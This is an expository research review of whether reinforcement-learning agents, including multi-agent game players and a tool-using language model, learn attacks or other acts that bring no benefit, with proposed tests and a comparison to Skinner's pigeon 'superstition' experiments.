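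Suppose half of an agent's games are the basic contest, and in the other half attacking raises the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. A simple critic might keep a separate baseline for each kind of game but only one bonus for attacking. If the agent attacks half the time in both, the best fit for that bonus is 0.2, so the useless threat looks 0.2 better than waiting. More games will not fix this, because the critic cannot represent a separate bonus for each kind of game. A larger network could, but it would still need enough games of the basic contest to learn that the threat is useless there.

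Research on trained networks gives some reason to think that TD critics spread little value from useful attacks to useless ones. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured how far a correction in one situation carries over to another by comparing the directions in which the two corrections would change the network. They found that TD learning easily leads to networks that generalise too little. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that networks trained on TD errors make updates much like those of a lookup table, whereas in networks trained by policy gradient, an update in one situation strongly affects the policy in others. If that holds for attacks, a habit of attacking would spread more readily through the policy than through the critic. That value spreads from useful attacks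 to useless ones is still only a prediction.

### A rival that the critic cannot see

The player in the sighted contest threatens 80% of weak rivals but only 20% of strong ones. A critic that sees only the acts and the results will learn these values:

- threatening: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- waiting: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of weak and strong rivals in the games where the player threatened, and they are reversed for the games where the player waited. Finding the effect of threatening itself requires the shares among all rivals, which are 0.5 each, as if someone had imposed the threat regardless of the rival's strength. Threatening and waiting then both come out at 0.60, as in the basic contest.

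The apparent gain of 0.36 comes entirely from the rival's strength. The player's chance of winning is 60 percentage points higher against weak rivals, and weak rivals are 60 percentage points more common after a threat, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the same gap in general terms. A learner needs to know the effect of imposing an act, and imposing it, unlike observing it, does not change what one should believe about the hidden factor.

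More data does not help, because both numbers accurately measure what followed each act, not what the act caused. After 1,000 games the apparent gain is about 12 times its standard error, and after 100,000 games about 125 times. A standard correction for learning from someone else's play also fails. It divides each result by the probability of the act, so that rare acts count for more. But the record shows only that the player threatened in half of its games, and using that figure gives 0.78 and 0.42 again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the correction fails because the true probability depended on the hidden factor. With the true rates of 80% and 20%, the correction would give 0.60 for both acts.

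*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that in such cases nobody can recover the rewards from the record alone. It instead uses proxies, which are observable quantities that carry enough information about the hidden factor. A rival's past results, for example, might serve as a proxy for its strength. The other remedy is to change how the agent acts. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, compare the problem to someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and comes to rely on it. Moving out of earshot would show whether the sunrise depends on the rooster. They rewarded an agent for seeking out situations that would break a suspect link, and its model of a small grid world became more accurate than one learned from random or ordinary play. They also show that when a model's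 inputs contain too little information to fit the world perfectly, the best-fitting version can depend on how the agent behaved while collecting the data, however much it collected.

### What happened with recorded games

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of confounding into twelve Atari games. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which do Q-learning with a neural network, on the games of a strong player that saw the whole screen, but masked part of the screen from the DQNs. In Pong, the mask covered the opponent. The strong player tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better than they are to a learner that cannot see the opponent.

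The game Boxing comes closest to testing whether learners overvalue useless aggression. The strong player fought aggressively, pressing its opponent in the middle of the ring, and scored 89.0. The learners saw only the left half of the ring. Two ordinary DQNs trained on the recorded fights scored −9.8 and −6.9, worse than random play, which scored 0.1.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. A DQN that played for itself with the same masked view, and so faced no confounding, scored only −0.62. Across all twelve games, on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the strong player, it averaged 0.13, while the two that learned from recordings averaged 0.10 and 0.09. It did worse than one or both of them in seven games. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from the masked view and short training, because all the learners had a million steps and the one that played for itself usually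 began to improve only after three million. It is also unclear from the scores whether the learners in Boxing had picked up the brawling.

Li and colleagues did much better with a pessimistic method, which averaged 1.04. The method updates the act the recorded player took as usual, and updates every other act as if it would have led to the worst possible result. In Boxing, the resulting agent held its ground on the left side, fought defensively and scored 71.5. Pessimism protects the agent's score but does not necessarily assign credit correctly. In the sighted contest, the method would value threatening at 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39 and waiting at 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, so the agent would still threaten every time.

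A confounded record can also be useful as a source of clues. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) treats a better-informed player's choice as a clue to what that player saw. In its toy example, a player who knows a hidden factor earns 0.6 on average. The best policy without that knowledge earns 0.4, and a policy that sees the player's choice before making its own earns 1.0. Similarly, if the sighted player wants to threaten, the rival is weak with probability 0.8. An agent could use this to decide whether to enter the contest, without having to carry out the threat.

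### Why some learners escape

Suppose instead that the sighted player learns from its own games by policy gradient, with a value baseline from a critic that cannot see strength. The baseline is 0.6 against every rival. Against weak rivals the player wins 90% of the time, so its results beat the baseline by 0.3 on average, but they do so after threats and waits alike. A threat changes the preference in proportion to 0.2 and a wait in proportion to −0.8, so the average push is

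0.3 × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0

Against strong rivals the surplus is −0.3 and the push is again zero. The baseline is wrong about every rival, but by the same amount for both acts, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The critic's inability to see the rival's strength only adds some noise. The average squared difference between result and baseline is 0.24, and it would fall to 0.15 if the critic could see that strength.

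An action-value critic lacks this protection because its estimate for the chosen act replaces the actual result. If it does not receive the rival's strength as an input, it values threats at 0.78 and waits at 0.42 against every rival, which pushes the player towards threatening both weak and strong rivals. The apparent gain shrinks slowly as the player threatens more often. In the contest where each threat subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the process stops, on average, only when the player threatens about 98% of weak rivals and 97% of strong ones. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the widely used algorithms PPO and A2C have state-value critics, while DDPG, TD3 and SAC have action-value critics.

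State-value critics can reintroduce the same error when the game continues after the threat. If the critic's input shows that a threat has just taken place, it will value that position at 0.78 and the position after waiting at 0.42, and the TD error carries the difference into the policy update. How much the final result corrects this depends on λ. If the result comes k steps after the threat and there is no discounting, the remaining bias is 0.36 × (1 − λ^k). For five steps and λ = 0.9, that is 0.15, three times what a threat subtracts from the return. At λ = 0.99 it is 0.02, and at λ = 1, when the policy learns from the full return, it is zero.

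Gözel found a similar dependence on λ in a control task, where an agent has to keep a quantity near zero while a hidden variable disturbs it. The best policy available to the agent did only 10.4% worse than an ideal controller that uses everything it has observed. Learning settled on a policy 35% worse than that best one with λ = 0, 33% worse with λ = 0.9, and under 2% worse with λ = 0.99. Neural networks trained with PPO roughly matched these predictions, and giving them the last 32 observations did not help. Neither the policy nor the critic could observe the hidden variable in this task, so the result concerns a critic misled by a hidden factor, not a player who knows more than the critic.

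Designers can also avoid the problem by giving the critic at least as much information as the policy has. Baisero and Amato show that a critic may lack some of the policy's information even if it sees the whole state of the game. In one of their tasks, an agent has to remember the colour of a beacon to know which exit to take. The state does not show whether the agent has already looked at the beacon, so a critic that sees only the state misjudges the agent's prospects. They solve this by giving the critic both the state and the agent's history. Ebi and colleagues prove that once the critic has that history, any further information about the state is safe to add. For the sighted player, telling the critic the rival's strength would be enough.

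## Have trained agents learned to attack without benefit, and how can one test for it?

Trained agents learn to attack when attacking increases their reward. There are hints that they also learn attacks that gain them nothing, but researchers have mostly counted attacks and added up rewards without checking what individual attacks achieved. There is better evidence that agents learn other kinds of useless acts. A fairly simple experiment could show whether agents learn useless attacks in any particular game.

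### Two early studies of tagging

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published two studies in which agents could temporarily remove each other from a game. In one, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two deep Q-learning agents into a small grid world called Gathering. Each apple an agent collects gives a reward of 1 and regrows after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits "tag" the rival, removing it from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no reward, so the only possible gain is the apples that the absent rival cannot take.

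Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in versions of the game with different delays, then measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. They fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tag removed the rival for longer. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily did not learn to tag.

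Correct credit assignment would produce all of this. When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, most of the conflicts they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent did better by tagging, whatever the other did, though both would have done better if neither had tagged. But their measure of aggression counts every shot, including those that missed and those that removed a rival who was nowhere near an apple. It may also include some random shots, because at the end of training the agents still chose one of their eight actions at random 10% of the time, which alone would make them fire in 1.25% of steps.

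In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 such agents into a "commons game". Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the next episode. One hit removes the target for 25 steps. The hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the attacker spends time aiming.

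For about the first 900 episodes, the agents lost less and less time to tagging. Perolat and colleagues explain that the agents found no benefit in tagging and learned not to do it. Some of the decline probably occurred because random agents fire often and the share of random acts fell from 100% to 10% during training. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the patches, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500 they took up tagging, at first where apples were very scarce and later "in situations of greater and greater abundance". The harvest recovered because tagging always kept some agents out of the game, which gave the apples time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam in a control experiment, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

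Tagging also benefited the individual agent. After 3,000 episodes, a policy that tagged earned more reward than one that did not, however many of the other agents tagged. In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could tag, and it took over a territory and collected more apples than the rest.

These comparisons cover whole policies, however, and a policy can earn more because of some of its tags while the others achieve nothing. The spread of tagging to places with more apples therefore has two possible explanations. Tagging may have helped there, since every absent rival left more apples to regrow. Or the networks may have learned that tagging was valuable when apples were scarce and applied that value to situations where tagging didn't help. Perolat and colleagues did not block individual tags to see what the attacker would have earned without them, so their results fit both explanations.

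### Attacks with no obvious benefit

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) came closer to the basic contest. Two agents trained with PPO moved around a room, picked up healing items and tried to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. In the simplest version, an agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived, and the game continued until both were dead. Killing the other agent earned no reward, and Fanti saw no significant advantage in aggression as long as the safe zone was big enough. After 10 million training steps, the agents did not seek each other out, but they almost always attacked when the other came within range.

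The agents gave up very little by attacking, because they chose whether to attack separately from how to move. In two other versions, the game ended as soon as one agent died, so an agent that killed its rival could earn no more reward. Agents in those versions learned not to attack each other. In one of them, they kept attacking when no rival was in range but almost stopped when one was. This fits the costly contest, where agents have a reason to learn to avoid threats only because each threat lowers their payoff.

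Agents sometimes kept attacking even when attacks had a downside. In games between two teams of two, they continued to attack rivals within range even when the game ended once only one team was left. Fanti suggests this may be due to chance or to the shared reward, which reduced the loss from a teammate's death.

The attacks in the simplest version may have been useful. A dead rival leaves more healing items for the survivor, drops whatever it was carrying and can no longer attack. Both agents also used the same network, so each faced an opponent that attacked on sight. Fanti judged the agents' behaviour by watching games and did not test whether attacking helped them live longer.

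Self-defence is a possible explanation in other cases too. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which presents a collection of test games, describes agents that received no special reward for attacking but became fairly aggressive after training alongside others that did. In one test, a visiting agent joins eight of them, and its best strategy is often to wait until they have fought each other and then claim the empty territory. A low score for the visitor can indicate that its policy is too aggressive, but it doesn't show how the policy became aggressive.

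Counting hits separately from shots helps test for attacks without benefit, as *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) does in a game about collecting apples and cleaning up dirt. Agents that trained against copies of themselves fired about 11,000 times during training and hit with 30% of their shots. A version that could switch from cooperating to defecting, trained against a PPO agent, fired about 60,000 times and hit with 20%. The misses removed nobody, though they may have kept a rival away. These counts are weak evidence of a lasting habit because they varied widely between runs and cover all of training, including the early period when agents were still learning to aim.

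The clearest examples of agents attacking against their own interest come from a study of punishment. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act. In some versions, eating a forbidden berry left a mark on the agent that others could see. An agent that hit a marked agent with a punishing beam gained a net 15 points, but if the target was unmarked, the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

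One version also forbade a harmless berry, and agents learned to punish those who ate it. The rule protected nobody, but agents earned 15 points each time they enforced it, so learning credited the punishment correctly. The rule also gave agents more practice at punishing and made them better at avoiding the poison. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a later account of this work, concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general.

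Attacks on unmarked agents, by contrast, carried a penalty and had no obvious benefit. Berries grew back quickly, so driving others away gained little. All the populations soon learned to make fewer such attacks, fastest where there were no rules and no rewards for punishing. But some populations with only the rule against poison later relapsed into attacking unmarked agents often. Köster and colleagues leave the cause open and note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. The agents may have generalized the value of hitting marked agents to unmarked ones. Populations with two forbidden berries did not relapse, perhaps because they had more practice at telling marked and unmarked agents apart. Nothing in the results shows that the agents credited these attacks for rewards that merely came afterwards.

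### Useless acts that were not aggressive

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes an apparent superstition in a game called Invest. The player collects coins and can hand some to one of three bankers, who pay back a larger sum later. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents with A2C, and all five learned to invest with the green banker, run to a corner on the far right and wait there for the money. Where the agent waits has no effect on the payout, and the trip delays its next investment.

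Bontrager and colleagues suspect that an agent wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the money arrived. They suggest that training then reinforced the trip along with the investment, and that the trip wasted too little time for training to remove it. But chance alone probably doesn't explain why five separately trained agents went to the same side of the map, though not all to the same corner. Bontrager and colleagues also point out that the run takes about as long as the investment takes to pay out, so an agent could tell from its position when to expect the money. The trip may have helped the agents learn that investing pays, even though it did not cause the payment.

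In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), a whole team receives a reward when any member makes progress and a penalty when the other team does. The developers thought such agents were prone to superstition because they receive rewards for events they had no part in. They therefore based each update on a larger batch of experience, so that more of the coincidences would cancel out.

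Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured useless acts more carefully in *Spurious Tool Use*, a study of language models. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where searching helps, and half were mathematical. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one training run, every factual question began with an irrelevant tag that looked like a reference to a web index. On a set of new school-level mathematics problems, adding the tag raised the model's rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the habit.

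In training, the tag appeared only where searching was useful, so the model had not credited correct answers to useless searches. It had learned to search when that helped and then searched on the wrong occasions. Tagging in the commons game could have spread from scarcity to abundance in the same way.

The habit depended on how reliably the cue signalled that a question called for a search. In runs with a different cue, an instruction about answer format, Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with this cue that called for a search. When the share was 80% or more, the cue raised searches on harder mathematics problems by 12 to 22 percentage points. At 70% or less, the increase was about two points at most. Similar cues for Python had little effect, apparently because the model had made little progress on the mathematics questions for which it needed Python. Each result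 comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues got rid of the habit by having another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. The cue then raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall.

These studies show that reinforcement learning can produce useless acts and keep them, but the acts they studied, running to a corner and searching the web, are not aggressive. Whether the same happens with attacks has to be tested separately.

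### Replacing attacks at random

One can test whether a trained agent's attacks help it by tossing a coin at the start of each game. The coin decides whether the agent's attacks go ahead or whether it waits each time it tries to attack. One then compares the win rates in the two conditions, counting only games in which the agent tried to attack at least once. Because the coin decides, hidden factors differ between the conditions only by chance. If a coin cancelled half of the threats in the sighted contest, the player would win 78% of the games in which it chose to threaten, whether or not the threat went ahead, because 80% of those rivals are weak in either case.

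In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) used a similar method on every kind of act. In randomly chosen situations, they replaced a trained agent's choice with a default act, usually a repeat of its previous one. They used the resulting successes and failures to rank situations by how much the agent's own choice mattered. In Pong, an agent that followed its policy in only the top 21% of situations, and the default in the rest, kept 90% of its score. Those situations came up often, so it was still making its own choice in 42% of steps. Evidently a trained agent can make many choices that hardly affect its score, and a useless attack could persist among them. But in Boxing, the simplified agents never reached 90% of the original score. Pouget and colleagues attributed such failures to the number of possible situations, which was too large for their tests to cover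 even after they simplified the screen. Repeating the previous act would also be a poor default for testing attacks, because the previous act may itself have been an attack.

The test needs a fair number of games. Suppose the agent wins 60% of games when its attacks go ahead and 55% when it waits instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

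n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 games

Detecting a fall in the win rate to 50% would take only about 385 games per condition, but detecting a fall to 59% would take about 38,000. Finding no difference therefore never proves that an attack is useless. If the agent won equally often in two sets of 1,500 games, the 95% confidence interval would still allow a difference of about 3.5 percentage points either way. One should also compare total rewards, because threats in the costly contest lower the reward without changing the win rate.

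A simulator can reduce the number of games by saving the position just before the first attack and playing on from it twice, with the same random events, once with attacks and once without. If attacking turned a loss into a win in 5% of games and never did the opposite, about 160 such pairs would be enough. (A later section explains how agents can use similar replays for training.)

In a fast game, though, an agent that waits instead of attacking may lose because it stood still, which would make its attacks look useful. A third condition can help, where the attack looks the same and takes as long but does nothing to the rival. The table shows how to read the main results.

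| Win rates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real attack, dummy attack and waiting all equal | Attacking makes no detectable difference |
| Real attack higher than dummy attack and waiting | Harming or removing the rival helps |
| Real and dummy attack equal, both higher than waiting | The harm is unnecessary; the movement or the display helps, or waiting is dangerous |
| Real and dummy attack equal, both lower than waiting | Attacking wastes time or exposes the agent |

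The rival may still back down if it can see the dummy attack. Hiding the attack in another set of games would show how much of the benefit comes from the rival seeing it.

An average over all attacks can also hide useless attacks among useful ones. In the commons game, one would need to compare real and blocked tags separately for places with few apples and places with many, using each agent's harvest instead of the win rate. Each comparison would need enough games of its own.

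### Attacks that deter rivals later

An attack may make no difference to the current game but still make the rival back down in later ones. Tossing a coin before each game to decide whether the agent attacks would miss this effect, because the same rival would play in games with and without attacks, and any lasting fear would raise the agent's win rate in both.

To detect deterrence, the coin should decide once for a whole series of games against one rival, and the rival must be able to remember earlier games or keep learning from them. One can then compare total wins per series. If attacks raise this total but have no effect within a single game, they help by deterring the rival. As a check, one can repeat the series with a rival that neither learns nor remembers, and the benefit should disappear. The sample size must be counted in series rather than single games, because games against the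 same rival are not independent. Where many agents learn together, as in the commons game, it must be counted in whole groups.

Deterrence would not necessarily explain why the agent learned to attack. If its return stops at the end of each game, an attack is not credited for the later wins it makes possible. Training would then have reinforced a useful behavior for another reason, or by chance.

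### Retraining with an attack that does nothing

Blocking attacks shows whether they help the finished agent, but not how it came to use them. They may have worked against weaker rivals early in training and then remained as a habit. To test whether learning itself favours useless attacks, one can train new agents in a game where attacks have no effect and see whether they attack more as training goes on. The game should also offer a useless act that is not aggressive, such as turning in a circle, which agents are as likely to choose as attacking at first. If the agents take up both acts equally often, the error is not specific to aggression.

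The average over all runs is not enough, because chance can push some policies towards attacking and others away from it, as it does in policy-gradient learning. With 20 runs, at least 15 would have to change in the same direction to make chance an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If attacks became more frequent in nearly all runs, that would suggest a systematic error, such as a critic that lacks information the policy has. If they became more frequent in about half the runs and less frequent in the rest, drift would be the more likely cause. If they became less frequent in nearly all runs, that would suggest that the agents had learned to avoid attacking because it has some disadvantage, perhaps only the time it takes.

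With a language model, one should also measure how often it attacks before reinforcement learning starts. Some models seem to improve even when their rewards are random, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes these apparent gains to the models having already been trained on the test problems. A model may likewise have picked up a tendency to threaten from its pretraining text, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that tendency without having created it.

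If the new agents ignore the useless attack although the original agent used it, the original agent's habit may have spread from situations where attacking worked. A last experiment could test this by making the attack effective when apples are scarce and useless when they are plentiful. If these agents attack when apples are plentiful more often than agents whose attacks never work, then learning to attack where it helps has led them to attack where it doesn't. The same explanation would then be plausible for the commons game. The results on web searches suggest that this spread is most likely when agents have learned to attack well and the two situations share a cue that usually signals a useful attack.

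## How close is the parallel with superstitious behaviour in animals?

The best-known animal parallel to a useless habit of threatening comes from pigeons. B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) reported that hungry pigeons seemed to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived, even though it had nothing to do with the food. Skinner's explanation fits some learning algorithms better than it fits pigeons. Later experiments found that most of what pigeons do in this situation is instinctive food-seeking, and that their attacks tend to come right after food rather than right before it.

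### Skinner's experiment

Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock gave the bird five seconds of access to food at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds each developed an act so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise, one thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and one tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

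Skinner thought that food strengthened whatever the bird was doing when the food arrived. The bird then did this more often, so it was more likely to be doing it at the next feeding. REINFORCE without a baseline has the same feedback loop. In the basic contest, after one win that follows a threat, the chance that the agent threatens and then wins in the next game rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

One of Skinner's birds hopped from side to side. When Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before almost stopping. The hopping returned when feeding resumed, but after Skinner extinguished it a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead, which suggested that chance had selected the act. The evidence was mostly informal, and Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner did not report how many sessions the birds had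 or how closely each act preceded the food.

### Why accident explains the pigeons badly

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept a much fuller record. They gave four pigeons food regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and noted when each of 16 kinds of behaviour occurred. Soon after eating, the birds did various things such as turning or flapping their wings. Later in the interval, they settled into one behaviour until food came. All four birds ended up pecking the wall that held the feeder.

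Skinner's theory does not easily explain how the pecking began. At first, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so food followed this act most often. It should have become stronger, but it dropped out abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the time since the last feeding had become a signal for food, much like the bell in Pavlov's experiments, and that pigeons peck when they expect food. They did not think this explained every case, because other acts sometimes lasted a long time.

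Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, most with four pigeons and food every 15 seconds. The birds behaved much like one another. They rarely pecked the wall. After eating, they often circled away from the feeder, then came back and stepped from side to side along its wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. If chance had selected these acts, different birds should have ended up with different ones.

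Timberlake and Lucas then tried to produce superstitions deliberately. They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave food regardless of what the birds did. Because the birds were already pecking or turning often, food would often have followed these acts by chance. Both habits faded quickly, and the birds returned to the usual behaviour at the wall. In another experiment, they withheld food for 12 sessions and then resumed feeding. The birds went back to their earlier acts, unlike Skinner's hopping pigeon.

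Real rewards and penalties also had less effect than one would expect if accidental rewards had caused the behaviour. When Timberlake and Lucas delivered food as soon as a bird had stayed near the feeder for three seconds, but kept the overall rate of feeding constant, the birds did not consistently spend more time there. In another experiment, going near the feeder cancelled the next food delivery. All four birds still began stepping and bobbing along the wall. One kept doing so, one soon stood further away instead, and the other two gradually stepped and bobbed less.

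The place where food appeared mattered more. When the feeder was in the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search for seed. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's normal search for food. They accepted that rewards could modify these acts, since most birds approached the wall less when doing so was penalised. But accidental rewards are weaker than the deliberate ones they used, and even those had modest effects.

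### Replies and the present state of the dispute

Skinner stood by his account. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he says he is "quite sure" of his original observation and has often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. He still held that nobody could predict which ritual a bird would develop. But a demonstration with one pigeon cannot show whether other pigeons would develop the same ritual. Timberlake and Lucas suspected that Skinner had watched his birds mainly early in training and had counted parts of one common pattern as separate superstitions. For example, turning usually comes early in the interval and head-bobbing late.

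Killeen and Pellón defended a broader role for reinforcement in 2013, arguing that the side activities animals take up between feedings are operants, meaning acts that their consequences maintain. Lopez Tolsa and Pellón (2024) cite that paper in *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead it just changed its name*. If Killeen and Pellón are right, food might reinforce acts that happen well before it, and the early part of the interval between feedings would not be free of reinforcement.

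The most recent detailed review, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* by Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), largely supports Skinner's critics and adds evidence from other birds. Ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behave much as pigeons do when food arrives regardless of what they do, while chickens scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

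Ingvarsson and Fernandez also draw on clinical practice. Therapists often give people free rewards, such as attention or snacks at set times, to reduce harmful behaviour. If accidental reinforcement were powerful, some of these rewards should strengthen the behaviour the therapist wants to stop. Researchers have seldom reported this effect, and it went away quickly when therapists withheld the reward for a few seconds after the behaviour. In a meta-analysis that the review cites, the treatment had a large average benefit.

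In *Rethinking Reinforcement*, Baum (2012) goes further and calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". Baum's alternative gives a large role to induction, in which events such as food prompt related behaviour without having to follow it. Skinner's version is still used, however. In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) treat it as established and use it to explain why people feel free.

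### What free rewards do to a useful act

Skinner's theory relies on contiguity, the closeness in time between an act and a reward. Contingency is how much the act changes the probability of the reward. In the basic contest, a win directly follows 30 of 50 threats, so contiguity is high. But the probability of a win is 0.6 with or without a threat, so contingency is zero.

Experimenters can use free rewards to separate contiguity (a reward closely follows an act) from contingency (the reward depends on the act). If a rat gets food for pressing a lever, the experimenter can start delivering food just as often when it has not pressed. Food still follows presses as closely and as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that animals and people respond less when such free rewards are added, and conclude that contiguity alone cannot sustain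 a behaviour.

Pigeons trained to peck a key for food show something similar. When food then arrived at about the same intervals whether or not they pecked, they usually pecked less, and often almost stopped. Pecking persisted in some experiments that used coloured lights. But a light that comes on before food can itself make pigeons peck, even when each peck cancels the food, so those results are poor evidence for accidental reinforcement.

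Policy-gradient learning also responds to contingency on average, although each update uses only the act and the reward that followed it. In the contest, the expected change in the preference for threatening, at a step size of 1, is

p(1 − p) × contingency

Suppose threats do work at first, raising the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9. At p = 0.5, the average push towards threatening is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 per game. If waiting later wins 90% of games too, the push falls to zero. An agent that had learned to threaten 95% of the time would then, on average, continue to do so, whereas an animal usually stops. A small penalty, such as the effort of pressing a lever, may account for some of this difference, as the loss of 0.05 per threat does in the costly contest.

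### A model that uses only contiguity

Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, asked how much of animal learning a rule based on contiguity alone could reproduce. Each act i has a strength V, and at every step the animal performs the strongest act. Without a reward, the strength changes by

V(t + 1) = aV(t) + ε(1 − a)

where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how long the strength persists, and ε is a random number drawn separately for each act. A reward adds bV(t), where b measures how strongly the reward arouses that act. The sum of a and b must stay below 1, or repeated rewards would make the strength grow without limit.

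A reward strengthens every act, but the act in progress gains most because it is already the strongest. With b = 0.2, for example, an act with a strength of 0.6 gains 0.12 and one with a strength of 0.4 gains 0.08. The model responds to contingency without calculating it. If reward comes only when the animal performs a particular act, that act gradually takes over. Delayed rewards work less well, because another act may be strongest by the time they arrive. Free rewards also weaken the effect, because some arrive during other acts and strengthen those more.

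Staddon and Zhang's model can also produce something that looks like superstition. They simulated four identical acts, with the parameters a at about 0.95 and b at about 0.05, and rewarded every step regardless of what the animal did. One act would dominate for hundreds of steps before another replaced it, but none was favoured in the long run. Rewarding only half the steps made the runs much shorter. Since pigeons in the real experiments get food far less often than that, Staddon and Zhang thought Skinner's process was unlikely to be the cause of the birds' behaviour, at least as their model represents it.

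Without a baseline, more frequent rewards also increase drift in REINFORCE. The variance of each change is 0.15 in the basic contest and would be 0.25 for an agent that always wins. With the value baseline, an agent that always wins doesn't drift, because the result never differs from the baseline. Unlike policy-gradient preferences, strengths in the model also fade by themselves. In the simulation of superstition, an act's strength would lose half its value in about 13 steps without rewards, so an early lead would soon disappear.

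Staddon and Zhang gave acts different settings in the model to explain a stranger finding. Animal trainers had taught a raccoon to put a wooden egg on a chute for food, but it later began "washing" the egg between its paws, which delayed the food. In the model, an act with high persistence and low arousal gains less from each reward but keeps the gains for longer. It can therefore overtake a less persistent act that earns every reward, even if no reward ever directly follows the persistent act. If attacking were an equally persistent tendency, rewards for something else could make an animal more aggressive. Staddon and Zhang did not test this with attacks.

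### Attacks come after food

If food accidentally reinforces attacks by arriving just after them, attacks should become more frequent as the next food delivery approaches. In most experiments, they become less frequent.

Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966), in *Extinction-induced aggression*, gave pigeons alternating periods with and without food rewards. When the food stopped, the birds attacked a nearby pigeon, and some attacked a stuffed model. The attacks lasted longer after more rewards and decreased with time since the last one. Birds attacked whether or not they had needed to peck a key for the food, and whether or not they had a history of competing with other pigeons. Azrin and colleagues looked for superstitious reinforcement of the attacks and did not find it. They concluded that the change from food to no food was unpleasant and provoked aggression.

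A study whose abstract appears on the website Behaviorist Book Club used a procedure closer to Skinner's. Four pigeons received free food every 90 seconds and could attack a target pigeon. All four attacked in most intervals, and they developed a tendency to attack just after food over the experiment. Experience therefore changed when they attacked, but it did not move the attacks towards the next feeding.

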